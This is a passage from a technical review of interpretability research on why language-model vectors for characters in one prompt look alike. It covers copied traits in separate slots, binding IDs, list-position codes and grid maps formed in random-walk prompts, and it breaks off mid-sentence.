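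The most useful measurements for this question come from Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, because they use the residual stream and build the baseline into the measure. They centre the vectors, so that the average over the data is zero, and scale them to an average squared length of 1. Then they average the dot product of two tokens that are τ positions apart:

$$c(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\left[\phi_{t-\tau} \cdot \phi_t\right]$$

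A value of zero means the tokens are no more alike than tokens from unrelated texts. The natural-language experiments tested five models, including Gemma 2 9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, on Wikipedia articles and a broad mix of English text.

Similarity between tokens falls with distance and levels off at a plateau above zero. In deeper layers, the decline is slower and the plateau is higher. When the researchers shuffled the positions of the tokens within each text, the decline disappeared but the plateau remained. The plateau is what all the tokens in a text have in common, and subtracting the text's average vector removes it. The plateau and the decline match the distinction in the made-up examples between text that affects every character equally and copying between neighbours.

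An artificial language shows where the two parts can come from. Cagnetta and Acevedo trained a small model on 32-token sequences generated by a hidden tree of rules. Before training, similarity was the same at every distance because the model spread its attention almost evenly over the context. After training, similarity changed in steps with distance, and each step ended where the influence of one hidden variable ended.

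In natural language, the team used sparse autoencoders, which break a vector into features such as a topic or a type of phrase, to study features that stayed active over long runs of tokens. Removing one such feature from the earlier tokens in a run reduced their similarity to the last token by 3% to 13%, depending on the model and the text. Removing a feature that was active at the start but did not persist changed the similarity by less than 1%. Nearby tokens are therefore alike at least partly because the same features are still active.

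Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, found that in two pretrained models, the similarity between two tokens a fixed distance apart also depends on where in the text they are. The team also reports that the 500 preceding tokens account for up to 80% of the variance in a token's vector. That figure also needs a baseline, because 500 random directions would account for about 12% of an unrelated vector with 4,096 dimensions, and more if all vectors tend to point in a similar direction.

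The pattern may differ inside individual attention heads. *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention* (Halevi, Tzach and colleagues, 2025) examines the most similar pairs of head outputs in BERT. These pairs were spread over long distances in early layers, very close together in the middle layers and slightly further apart at the end. The study used dot products without correcting for vector length, so long vectors could dominate, and head outputs are only what attention adds to the residual stream.

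### From tokens to entities

No published study appears to measure the same entities both together in one prompt and apart in separate prompts. Based on the token measurements, two characters in one prompt will probably score above the baseline whatever their properties. The measurements give much less evidence about whether nearness would change which characters look most alike.

In the three-character prompt, neighbouring characters' full stops are four tokens apart, and Alice's and Carol's are eight apart. The plateau adds about the same amount to every pair, so the ranking depends on how far similarity falls between distances of four and eight. But in ordinary writing, tokens four apart often describe the same person or thing, and tokens further apart are more likely to describe different ones. None of the distance measurements separate these cases, so some of the decline could come from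 changes of subject. If so, the decline would overstate how alike two neighbouring characters are.

Other differences could have the opposite effect. Ethayarajh found that the vectors for words such as "the", "of" and "to" vary more between contexts than those for almost any other words. If full stops behave similarly, their vectors may contain more information about the surrounding text than an average token's vector does.

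Cagnetta and Acevedo also point out that their measure counts information only if the model stores it in the same direction at both tokens. It would therefore miss traits copied into separate directions, and Bogdan and Lindsey found that most traits are copied this way.

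## How a token stores the previous entity's traits

Bogdan and Lindsey (April 2026) provide the most direct evidence on where a copied trait is stored. They asked whether the vector at one token can hold two characters' traits at once and, if so, how the model keeps the two sets apart. The answer matters for similarity because a copy of Alice's trait makes Bob's vector more like hers only if it points in a direction that her own vector also uses.

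### The multi-slot probe

Each of the 10,000 prompts describes eight characters, each with one of 15 traits. The descriptions convey these traits through habits, such as waking at dawn without an alarm or being drawn to jigsaw puzzles. Each character's description has four full stops, and each full stop gives one vector from layer 45 of Qwen3-32B, for a total of 32 vectors per prompt.

An ordinary probe returns only one trait for each vector, but the vector at Bob's full stop may hold both Bob's trait and Alice's. Bogdan and Lindsey therefore built a probe from several classifiers, which they call slots, and let it learn which slot to use for which character.

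Each slot *k* has its own weights and turns the vector *h<sub>t</sub>* at full stop *t* into a prediction *f<sub>k</sub>*(*h<sub>t</sub>*) over the 15 traits. For every combination of a full stop *t* and a character *e*, the probe also has a set of routing probabilities, one per slot, which add up to 1. It predicts the character's trait by mixing the slots' predictions in those proportions:

$$\hat{y}_{t,e} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} r_{t,e,k}\, f_k(h_t)$$

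Training adjusts the slots and the routing together to maximize prediction accuracy, and no slot has a preset purpose. With two slots, the probe might learn to use the first for Bob's trait at Bob's full stops and the second for Bob's trait at Carol's full stops. The first slot would then also handle Carol's trait at Carol's full stops. A slot used this way stands for a role, such as "the character being described now", and its weights have to work for everyone who takes that role.

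### What the probe recovers

The table gives the accuracy over all combinations of full stop and character. Random guessing would score 6.7%.

| Model | 1 slot | 2 slots | 3 slots | 4 slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 29.7% | 47.0% | 54.2% | 56.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 29.7% | 46.6% | 51.0% | 51.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28.7% | 44.1% | 49.7% | 50.3% |

These figures look low for vectors that are supposed to hold traits clearly, partly because most of the predictions are hard. The probe has to predict a character's trait at every full stop from that character's description onwards, which makes 144 combinations of character and full stop per prompt. Only 32 of them concern the character currently being described, and another 28 concern the one just before. In the other 84, the character was described at least two descriptions earlier.

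A single slot must give the same answer at a full stop whichever character the question is about. If the traits are independent and all combinations count equally, a slot that always identified the current character's trait would score about 27%, including chance matches. A second slot that always identified the previous character's trait would add 18 percentage points. In Qwen3-32B, the second slot added 17.3 points, so the previous character's trait seems to be almost as easy to read as the current one's. This calculation is rough, because a probe can also gain a little by outputting a trait that several earlier characters share.

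The routing supports this reading, since one slot handles the current character and another handles the previous one. Accuracy is highest for the current character, somewhat lower for the previous one, and drops sharply for earlier ones, except the first. The first character's trait stays readable through the rest of the prompt, and a third slot mostly handles it. By the same arithmetic, reading that trait perfectly at later full stops would add about 16 points. The third slot added 7.2, so the trait persists but is much less clear.

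The slot design could have created this pattern by forcing different characters to share weights. To check, Bogdan and Lindsey trained a separate classifier for each combination of full stop and character, with no slots or routing. Accuracy followed the same pattern. It was high for the current character, lower for the previous one and fell quickly after that, but persisted for the first character. Overall accuracy was 50.3%, compared with 56.3% for the four-slot probe, even though there were far more classifiers. Each classifier could learn only from its own combination, whereas a slot learns from all the characters routed to it.

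### How separate the slots are

The probe would need two slots even if the directions for current and previous traits overlapped a good deal, so its accuracy doesn't show how separate they are. Bogdan and Lindsey therefore compared the weights of the two slots and found a correlation of only *r* = .11. If the weights average zero, this equals their cosine and corresponds to an angle of about 84 degrees. A detector for "the current character is tall" and one for "the previous character was tall" thus respond to almost unrelated patterns in the vector.

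Copies might end up in new directions simply because random matrices put them there. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) studied induction circuits in a two-layer model. When the previous-token head copies a token's embedding, the matrix *W<sub>O</sub>W<sub>V</sub>* turns "the token here is *a*" into "the previous token was *a*". In a simplified version of the model, the matrices that do this stay at their random starting values. A random matrix sends a vector to a direction nearly perpendicular to the original, with a cosine of around 1/√*d* in *d* dimensions, or about 0.014 for 5,000 dimensions. The copy is therefore in a new direction from the start, and the second layer only has to learn to look for it there.

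Trained matrices are not random, and 0.11 is well above 0.014, so some overlap may remain. But on this account, copies differ from originals by default, and a model would need training to make them similar.

The second comparison measures how similar the weights are for each of the 105 pairs of the 15 traits, first within the current-entity slot and then within the prior-entity slot. This is representational similarity analysis applied to two parts of the same vector. The two sets of similarities correlated at *r* = .34, so one set accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the other.

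This correlation is lower than a plain remapping would give. A large random matrix roughly preserves the angles between vectors, so traits that were close together before copying would stay close, and the correlation would be near 1. The low value suggests that the prior-entity slot is more than a rotated version of the current-entity slot. Low-rank heads may pass on only part of a trait, or several heads may write different parts in different layers. Noise in the fitted weights would also lower the correlation, so it's hard to know how much of the difference is real.

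### Weights are not the same as encodings

A more serious problem is that both correlations compare the directions a probe reads from, which can differ from the directions in which the model stores the information. A brain-imaging paper, *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, shows why with a small example. Suppose one measurement equals the quantity of interest minus some noise, and a second measurement is just the noise. Adding them recovers the quantity perfectly, so the best predictor weights both equally, although the second is unrelated to the quantity.

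A correlation of .11 between the probe's weights for the current and previous slots doesn't establish that the model's own directions are nearly perpendicular. Suppose a model stored current and previous tallness in directions with a cosine of 0.6. To read one while ignoring the other, the probe would have to tilt its weights away from the other's direction. Within the plane of those two directions, its two sets of weights would then have a cosine of −0.6. Noise that both sets of weights have to cancel could push that value back towards zero.

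A more direct approach is to average the model's vectors over many texts for each property and compare the averages. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) come closer to this in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, which studies a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had a model write dialogues in which two speakers had randomly chosen emotions, then derived vectors for 171 emotions by grouping activations according to who felt the emotion and whose turn it was. The vectors for the current speaker's emotion were nearly perpendicular to those for the other speaker's emotion. It made little difference whether the speaker was the human or the AI assistant, and the pattern also held when they replaced these labels with generic characters.

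This supports the idea that models separate "the one being dealt with now" from "the other one" by direction. However, the two studies' findings differ on internal structure. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the similarities among the 171 emotions were highly consistent between the two sets of vectors, whereas Bogdan and Lindsey found only *r* = .34 for traits. The difference could come from using averaged activations instead of probe weights, the larger set of concepts, or the models. The emotion study isn't a clean test of copying, since its vectors for the other speaker seem to include how the present speaker might react. The studies are also not fully independent, because Lindsey is an author of both.

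### The three characters with separate slots

In the earlier worked example, Bob and Carol became the most similar pair because the copies kept their original directions. Here is the same example with a mark (′) on the copies to show that they have directions of their own:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Alice} &= n_A + \text{tall} + x \\
\text{Bob} &= n_B + \text{cool} + x + \tfrac{1}{2}(n_A' + \text{tall}') \\
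\text{Carol} &= n_C + \text{tall} + x + \tfrac{1}{2}(n_B' + \text{cool}')
\end{aligned}
$$

As before, *n* stands for a name and *x* for the shared text, and every component vector has length 1. If each marked vector is perpendicular to everything else, Bob and Carol have only the shared text in common. Their representations have a dot product of 1 and each has length √3.5, so their cosine is 1/3.5, or 0.29. Alice and Carol have both the shared text and tallness in common, so their cosine is 2/√10.5, or 0.62.

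The middle column below shows the results if each copy instead has a cosine of 0.11 with its original. The real overlap is unknown, so the column uses the correlation between the probe's weights as an illustration.

| Pair | Same trait? | Copies in the original directions | Overlap of 0.11 | Perpendicular copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bob | no | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Alice and Carol | yes | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
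| Bob and Carol | no | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.29 |

When the copied traits have separate directions from the originals, the two tall characters are again clearly the most similar pair, and a small overlap between the directions makes little difference. Bob and Carol would become the most similar pair only if the cosine between the copied and original directions exceeded about 0.77.

The amount of copied information is the same in all three columns. A probe along the tall′ direction can still detect that the character before Bob was tall, however dissimilar Alice's and Bob's vectors are. Bob's vector can therefore contain information about Alice even when their cosine similarity is low, and finding that information with a probe does not show that copying has inflated the similarity.

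The probe result covers only traits, so it doesn't show whether names also move to new directions. If the names stayed in their original directions while the traits moved, Alice and Bob would have a cosine of 0.46, and Bob and Carol 0.43. Both would be higher than in separate prompts but below the tall pair's 0.62.

Context still has some effect on similarity even with separate directions. Suppose the prompt continues with "David is brave." Bob and David have different traits, but each comes right after a tall character, so both vectors contain tall′ at half strength. This adds only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to their dot product and raises their cosine from 0.29 to 0.36. At full strength, both following a tall character would make two vectors as similar as both being tall would.

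A researcher could easily miss this, since Bob and David aren't neighbours and have no trait in common. It could also bias an experiment if certain traits tend to follow others. For example, if cool and brave characters usually came after tall ones, "cool" and "brave" would look related because both followed "tall". Shuffling the order of traits across many prompts would break this link on average, though individual pairs of characters would still be affected.

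The first character's trait persists, so the vectors for Carol, David and everyone after them may all carry a trace of Alice's trait in the same direction. That trace would act like part of the shared text, making these vectors somewhat more alike than they would be in separate prompts. Bogdan and Lindsey didn't test this, and the effect may be weak, since the first character's trait was harder to read than the previous one's.

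### What the model uses the copy for

A probe can find information that a model never uses, so Bogdan and Lindsey ran four experiments on Qwen3-32B's answers. They gave the model lists of six characters in which, for example, Alice (tall), Bob (cool), Carol (funny) and David (brave) appeared in a row. They then altered the vectors for one part of the list to see which answers changed.

In the first experiment, the researchers asked the model who came after Alice. The correct answer was Bob. They also ran a version of the list with Alice and Carol swapped, so that David came after Alice. They then copied the activations from Bob's and David's sentences in the swapped version into the original run, a technique called activation patching, and left the activations in Alice's and Carol's sentences unchanged. The model's answer shifted from Bob towards David, so it had relied on information about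 the previous character stored in Bob's and David's tokens. Patching only the keys, which determine how much attention a token receives, had more effect than patching only the values, which hold the content that attention moves. This is consistent with the model searching for a token that records "the previous character was Alice" and then giving the name of the character described there.

The second experiment asked whether any adjacent characters had opposite traits. None did, and the researchers tried to make the model report a conflict between Alice and Bob by altering the vector at "cool". They first computed the average vector at a trait word for each possible trait of the preceding character, using 1,000 lists. Then they added a small multiple of the difference between two of these averages:

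$$\Delta = 0.1\,\big(v^{\text{prior}}(\text{uncool}) - v^{\text{prior}}(\text{tall})\big)$$

This change replaces some of the stored information that "the previous character was tall" with "the previous character was uncool", while the word "tall" in Alice's sentence stays the same. The model became more likely to answer "yes", and less likely when the researchers applied the change in reverse. Altering the input to the feed-forward layers had this effect, but altering the keys and values did not. The feed-forward layers at Bob's token therefore seem to compare the two traits directly. Patching in activations from a list with a real conflict would have been a poor test because those activations might already contain the result of the comparison.

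Such a comparison works only if Bob's token keeps the two characters' traits apart, which may be one reason why models develop separate slots.

The other two experiments tested the model's answers about single characters, and the copy made almost no difference. When the model was asked whether anyone on the list was tall, putting a tall Alice's activations into her own sentence made it answer "yes". Putting the matching activations into Bob's sentence had almost no effect, even though a probe could read there that the previous character was tall. Both results were similar when the model had to complete "The tall character is named".

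The model seems to answer such questions by going back to the tokens that first described the character. He et al. found that Qwen3-8B retrieved names in a similar way, late in the network. When the final position could attend to a name only within a limited window of layers, the model never recovered the name from windows in the first half of the network, but often did from windows in the second half. The model also needed the name's own token. When a separate test blocked the final position from attending to the name at all, almost every answer was wrong, even though other tokens could still absorb information about the name.

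Two vectors can therefore share a trace that is readable and relevant to one task but has no effect on another. Bob's and David's vectors, for example, might be more alike because both characters follow a tall one. The model could use this information about the previous character to compare neighbours, but there is no evidence from these tests that it would treat Bob or David as tall.

### How far the result extends

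The slot results are consistent across the three models in the table, but those models come from only two families, and the results cover only full stops at one depth. The probe could find a different arrangement in earlier layers, where less information has moved, or at other tokens, such as names. Bogdan and Lindsey's experiments on the model's answers intervened at all layers, but they used only short lists with one trait per character.

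In conversations where a user and an AI assistant took turns describing characters, the current and previous slots appeared again, but Qwen3-32B also had a slot that held earlier characters described by the same speaker. Characters from the user's turns persisted slightly more strongly than those from the assistant's. Which characters' traces overlap in a conversation may therefore depend on who described them as well as on which character came just before. The clean slot structure broke down when a turn described several characters, so it is risky to assume separate directions in ordinary stories, where people appear together and the text switches between them.

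Newer models may also handle two characters on one token differently. Bogdan and Lindsey tested models on sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", which push a model to link two people and two actions to the word "food". Qwen3-32B was barely better than chance at identifying who did what, and much larger open models often failed too, though most models were almost perfect when each person had a separate sentence. The most reliable models on the difficult sentences were Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were among the newest tested. They may use more elaborate slots, combine each person and action into a single vector, or spread the two links over neighbouring tokens. Each option would affect cosine similarity differently, but the researchers could not check which one these models use because they are closed.

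## How position in a list makes entities alike

Models also record each entity's position in a list as part of that entity's vector. Like copying, this can make two characters look alike whatever their traits.

### Binding IDs

The evidence comes mainly from research on binding, the problem of tracking which attribute belongs to which entity. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave models short texts that place Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. To say which city Bob lives in, a model has to connect him with Thailand, not France.

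They propose that the model gives each pair a label, called a binding ID. Alice and France get ID 0, and Bob and Thailand get ID 1, whatever the names and countries are. When the question mentions Bob, the model retrieves the country with the same ID. Binding IDs are numbered from the start of the list, unlike the previous section's slots, which depend on which character the text is currently describing.

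In the simplest version of this account, the model adds a vector for the ID to a vector for the content:

$$\text{entity: } f_E(e) + b_E(k) \qquad\qquad \text{attribute: } f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

Here *f* depends only on the name or country, and *b* depends only on the place *k* in the list. The formula implies that any two names with the same ID share a component. It doesn't imply that "Alice" and "France" have a high cosine similarity, because entities and attributes have separate binding vectors.

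Several interventions on LLaMA-30B support the account. When the researchers replaced the activations at "France" with those at the first country of another text, the model connected Alice with the new country. They also gradually swapped the positions that rotary encoding assigns to the two names. The answers barely changed, so the model wasn't finding Bob's country by his token position. This matters for similarity because rotary encoding doesn't act on the residual stream, where the binding vectors are.

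To test whether the model simply adds the ID, Feng and Steinhardt averaged the difference between the representations of the second and first names over 500 texts. The names themselves should cancel out, leaving *b<sub>E</sub>*(1) − *b<sub>E</sub>*(0). Adding this difference to the first name's representation and subtracting it from the second's should swap their IDs. They did the same for the countries and measured how often the model's answers still fitted the original text.

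| IDs exchanged | Question about first entity | Question about second entity |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| countries only | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| names only | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Swapping one set of IDs reversed nearly all the answers, and swapping both sets restored them because the IDs matched again. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

Binding vectors also transfer between tasks. In texts with three people and three countries, where guessing would score 0.33, the model scored 0.88 with vectors estimated from the same task, 0.71 with vectors from a task about coloured shapes, and 0.47 with vectors from a task with longer biographical attributes. This suggests that the second characters in two unrelated prompts often share part of their vectors. The mechanism isn't universal, since one question-answering task used a different one.

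### Are neighbouring places alike?

Feng and Steinhardt found that the codes for places in a list form a continuous space, so position can make neighbours in one prompt alike, as well as making second characters resemble other second characters. They removed the difference between the two IDs in a text, which reduced accuracy to chance, and then added new pairs of vectors. Many combinations of the original binding vectors worked as IDs, including some that the model would not normally produce. Accuracy stayed near 50% when the two new vectors were close together and was consistently high when they were far apart.

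That experiment shows that the model confuses nearby codes. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) provides the missing evidence that neighbours in a list have nearby codes. Each text in the study lists seven objects in seven boxes, beginning "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M", and ends with a question about what one of the boxes contains. The researchers recorded the vector at the box's letter in the question and applied PCA. In the middle layers of Llama-2-7B, most visibly around layer 8, the vectors lined up along one direction in the order the boxes were listed.

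The team then moved Box Z's vector along this direction in equal steps. After one step, the model answered that Box Z contained the stone, and after two, it answered the map, the third object. The third step did not change the answer, and the fourth changed it to the string, skipping the coat. According to the team, each list position covers a range of values along the direction, so a step can stay within one range or skip the next.

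The team ran two controls to test whether the direction reflected token position instead of order. In the first, they put filler phrases of various lengths before the list, and the boxes' values on this direction had almost no correlation with the filler's length. On its own, this result rules out only distance from the start of the prompt as the explanation, because the filler moves every box equally. In the second, they inserted repeated mentions of a stock pair so that boxes with different places in the order had the same token position, and the vectors still lined up by order.

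These results are limited to vectors from the question, where the box appears for the second time. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) examines the vectors for attributes in the description itself, using Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. It reports a grid with one direction for the order of the entities and another for the order of the relations. For example, suppose a text gives Sean's birthplace and current city, then Jose's. Sean's two cities are close along the first direction because they belong to the same person. The two birthplaces are close along the second because birthplace is the first relation in both descriptions. Two cities can therefore have partly similar vectors even if the cities themselves have nothing in common.

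The codes for list positions may also be unevenly spaced. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) studies lists of facts about different people and finds that the codes for successive facts get closer together later in the list. If the same is true of a list of characters, the seventh and eighth would have closer position codes than the first and second. The study also used vectors for order of mention to steer a model's answer towards a chosen fact. In Qwen this worked 75.6% of the time with four facts and 33.7% with eight, and it worked best when the chosen fact came first. In Llama it worked 20.1% of the time with four facts and 7.2% with eight.

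Language models also encode position over much longer distances. In *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models*, Pink, Vo and colleagues (2026) gave two Llama 3.1 models a whole novel and asked which of two 50-word passages came first. The models did much better when the passages were far apart, and they relied on a one-dimensional code for position in the text. This makes it more plausible that nearby positions have similar codes in general, although the passages were not entities in a list.

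### How much position could add

For two characters *i* and *j*, suppose that everything about their names and traits is perpendicular to the binding vectors. The dot product of their vectors then splits into two terms:

$$h_i \cdot h_j = f_i \cdot f_j + b(i) \cdot b(j)$$

The first term depends on who the characters are and what they are like. The second depends only on their positions in the list and is larger when their binding vectors point in similar directions.

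In another version of the example with Alice (tall), Bob (cool) and Carol (tall), there is no copying and no other shared text. Each entity's representation has a name part and a trait part of length 1, plus a position part. The position parts of neighbours have a cosine of 0.8. If the position part's direction turns by the same angle from one place to the next, Alice's and Carol's position parts have a cosine of 0.28.

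| Pair | Same trait? | Neighbours? | Position part of length 1 | Position part of length 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bob | no | yes | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Alice and Carol | yes | no | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| Bob and Carol | no | yes | 0.27 | 0.42 |

The neighbours become more alike than the two tall characters once the position part is about 1.4 times as long as the trait part. These numbers are made up, as in the earlier examples, but one published measurement gives a sense of scale. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) put a list of 15 software tools in five different orders and compared each tool's vectors. In Qwen 3 4B and three Gemma 3 models, the tool's identity accounted for 15.0% to 17.6% of the variance in the vectors, and its place in the list for 3.3% to 3.9%. Identity accounted for 4.3 to 4.9 times as much variance as position.

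In our example, the same ratio is about 4.5 when the position part has length 1 and about 2 when it has length 1.5. If characters behave like tools, the tall pair would still be the more similar one. But a tool's identity includes everything that distinguishes it from other tools, and a single trait may account for much less of a character's vector. The position part could then outweigh the trait, even though it is small compared with the character's whole identity.

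### Using the similarity to match names with attributes

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) look for this kind of similarity on purpose in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, to read whole statements from a model's vectors. Given "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist.", ordinary probes can find two names and two occupations, but not who does which job. The researchers match each occupation with the name whose vector is most similar to its own within a small part of the space called the binding subspace.

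To find this subspace, they began with a text containing two pairs and moved the pairs' binding vectors to their midpoint, so that the model could only guess which attribute went with which name. They then calculated which small changes to a name and an attribute, made together, would best restore the right answer. Fifty dimensions were enough. When they swapped two names' values in these dimensions, the model swapped the names' attributes.

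Words in the same sentence might have been similar only because they were close together. The team therefore tried a single sentence that names two people and then their two countries, in matching order. The vectors still grouped by person. The probes also worked on short stories and Spanish translations, although the team had trained them only on simple templates. The probes' statements overlapped with the correct ones about as much as the answers the model gave when asked directly, but on the Spanish texts the probes recovered the complete set less often than direct questions did.

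With three people, the similarity measure did not clearly separate the second from the third. Feng and colleagues suspect that their subspace is incomplete or includes unrelated directions. Closely spaced codes for neighbouring list positions could also contribute, though the researchers didn't test this.

These probes rely on the similarity that the prompt creates between "Greg" and "nurse", but a researcher comparing characters' traits would want to exclude it.

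### What changes in long lists

Position codes work well in lists of two or three pairs, but much less well in longer ones. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) found in *Mixing Mechanisms* that models combine position with two other ways of finding an answer. In their main example, the model reads "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea" and has to say what Tim loves. In a second prompt, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the model has to say what Ann loves.

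The researchers took the vector at the last token of the second prompt, just before the model retrieves "pie", and copied it into the first. The new answer shows what the vector contained:

| Mechanism | What the copied vector contains | Answer in the first prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | the second place in the list | jam |
| Lexical | the name in the question, Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | a pointer to the word "pie" | pie |

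If the copied vector had no effect, the answer would remain "tea". To check whether the vector in the reflexive result already contained the answer, the team changed "pie" in the second prompt to "cod", a word that doesn't appear in the first. The model did not answer "cod", so the vector must have contained a pointer to a word missing from the first prompt. When they copied the vector from one layer later, after retrieval, the model did answer "cod".

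Models need the reflexive mechanism because attention reads only earlier tokens. For the question "Who loves tea?", the answer, "Tim", comes before "tea" in the list, so the vector at "Tim" can't encode what he loves. The vector at "tea" can instead carry a pointer back to "Tim".

In lists of 20, the positional mechanism dominated for the first and last few items. In the middle it accounted for only about 20% of the answers in Gemma-2-2B, and many of the wrong answers were items close to the right place. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match to that model's answer probabilities, a formula that assumed purely positional retrieval scored 0.44, which was worse than the 0.50 from assuming all the items were equally likely. A formula that combined all three mechanisms scored 0.95. The pattern held in nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with up to 72 billion parameters. The team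 tested all nine models on two tasks, but only two of the models on the full set of ten.

In the entities' own vectors, which are the most relevant to similarity, a classifier and PCA plots could separate the first and last items by position, but the middle items overlapped heavily, and more so in longer lists. The tenth and eleventh characters in a long list may therefore have almost the same position component in their vectors, while the first character's is distinct. The team did not report cosine similarities, so the effect on the similarity between full vectors is unknown.

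Longer lists also contain more text, which could have caused the overlap and the retrieval errors. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this explanation for the retrieval errors by adding sentences without entities to lists of 3 to 19 items until each was as long as a list of 20. The padded lists behaved much like unpadded lists with the same number of items, so the number of entities mattered more than the length. But with 10,000 tokens of filler between the items, the positional signal almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first item.

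### Why separate prompts do not remove position

Putting each character in a separate prompt prevents copying between them, but it makes every character the first in its list, so their vectors all have the same position part. Later sentences can't affect Alice's vectors, so her position part is the same whether she is the only character in the prompt or the first of three.

In the example with a position part of length 1, the two tall characters have a cosine of 0.67 in separate prompts, and characters with different traits have 0.33. These are higher than the 0.43 and 0.27 for the same pairs in the shared prompt, because all the characters now have identical position parts. So position alone can make characters from separate prompts look more alike than characters from the same prompt. But in separate prompts position contributes equally to every pair, so the tall characters are the most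 similar however long the position part is.

The size of this constant part is unknown. Feng and Steinhardt could estimate only differences such as *b*(1) − *b*(0), because adding a fixed vector to every *b* and subtracting it from every *f* leaves the sums unchanged. These differences are enough to show that moving Bob from second place to a prompt of his own removes whatever his vector received from Alice's description and also replaces its code for second place with the code for first. His similarity to Carol could shift because of either change.

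## How adjacent words in a random walk come to form a map

The characters in a prompt differ in name, trait, place in the list and distance from one another, so it is hard to tell which of these makes their vectors alike. The effect of distance is easier to isolate in a text that contains only unrelated words, where a hidden grid determines which words can be adjacent. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, found that the words' vectors come to form a map of the grid, although the prompt never mentions it.

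### The grid-tracing task

The researchers place 16 common words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a 4 by 4 grid. They start at one word and repeatedly step to a random horizontal or vertical neighbour, writing down each word they reach. The resulting prompt might begin "apple bird milk sand sun plane opera" and can run to 1,400 words. The model's task is to predict a word next to the current one on the grid.

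Park and colleagues mainly used Llama-3.1-8B. At various points in the walk, they averaged the residual-stream vectors for each word over its occurrences in the last 50 tokens, then applied PCA to the 16 averages. As the walk got longer, the plot of the first two components at layer 26 of 32 came to resemble the grid, with neighbouring words next to each other and the outer words somewhat squeezed together.

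To measure the fit, the team used Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared distances between neighbours:

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\, \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2$$

Here *h<sub>i</sub>* is the average vector for word *i*, and *A<sub>ij</sub>* is 1 if words *i* and *j* are neighbours on the grid and 0 otherwise. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance equals 2 − 2 cos(*h<sub>i</sub>*, *h<sub>j</sub>*), so low energy means neighbours have high cosine similarity.

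The energy would also be zero if all 16 words had the same vector, but the vectors would then contain no information about the grid. Park and colleagues rule this out because the words stay apart in the plots and the energy never reaches zero. The results were similar, though noisier, when they standardised the vectors first.

Energy fell as the walk got longer and reached its minimum shortly before the model's predictions began to improve quickly. The team concludes that the model reorganises its vectors to reflect the grid, and that this allows it to predict valid steps. They hypothesise that the model runs an internal process that minimises the energy.

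To support this, they prove that if a set of vectors minimises the energy without collapsing, its first two principal components are the spectral embedding, a standard set of coordinates for drawing a graph on a plane. The cosine similarity between the model's components and these coordinates was about 0.95 for the square grid, 0.93 to 0.94 for a ring and about 0.75 for a hexagonal grid. But the match shows only that the vectors resemble the minimiser in two dimensions, and any process that makes neighbours more alike could produce a similar result.

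Park and colleagues also considered whether the model just copies what came next to a word earlier in the walk. By their formula, a model that needed to see a word only once would be right about 98% of the time after 100 tokens on a 25-word grid. Llama's accuracy rose more slowly, in two distinct phases, so they rejected this explanation. But the formula assumes perfect copying after one sighting (or two, in another version). A copying circuit that became more reliable with repetition would also improve slowly. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), which uses the grid task on models with up to 3 billion parameters, treats similar markers only as the points where copying becomes possible.

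### A simpler explanation

In a random walk, each word is a grid neighbour of the word before it. Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, argues that this can account for both the model's predictions and the map. After "apple", an induction circuit predicts a word that followed "apple" earlier, which is always a valid step. Previous-token heads add content from the preceding word, which is a neighbour, to each word's vector. Over a long walk, each neighbour of "bird" precedes it about equally often, so the average vector for "bird" contains "bird" plus an even mixture of its neighbours.

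Arditi tested this by switching off attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B. He ranked all 1,024 heads twice, once by how strongly they behaved like previous-token heads and once by how strongly they behaved like induction heads, using repeated sequences of random tokens. He then set the outputs of the top heads in each ranking to zero and ran the model on 16 walks. He measured accuracy as the total probability that the model gave to valid next words. Random guessing among the 16 words would score about 0.2.

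| Heads switched off | Accuracy | Map at layer 26 |
|---|---|---|
| none | about 0.90 | clear grid |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 | not reported |
| top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 | grid remains |
| top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 | disrupted |

Removing either kind of head badly damages the predictions, but only removing the previous-token heads disrupts the map. Losing 32 important heads is therefore not enough to make the map disappear. It would be useful to know what removing random heads does to the map. Arditi also judges the map from plots, without a measure such as Dirichlet energy.

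We also can't conclude from the ablation that copying produces the map directly. Every later layer depends on the output of the previous-token heads, so switching them off could disrupt some other process that builds the map. Arditi therefore asks whether copying would be enough on its own to produce it.

### One round of mixing

Arditi's toy model gives each word a random vector of 4,096 numbers, the size of Llama's residual stream, and adds the average of its neighbours' vectors:

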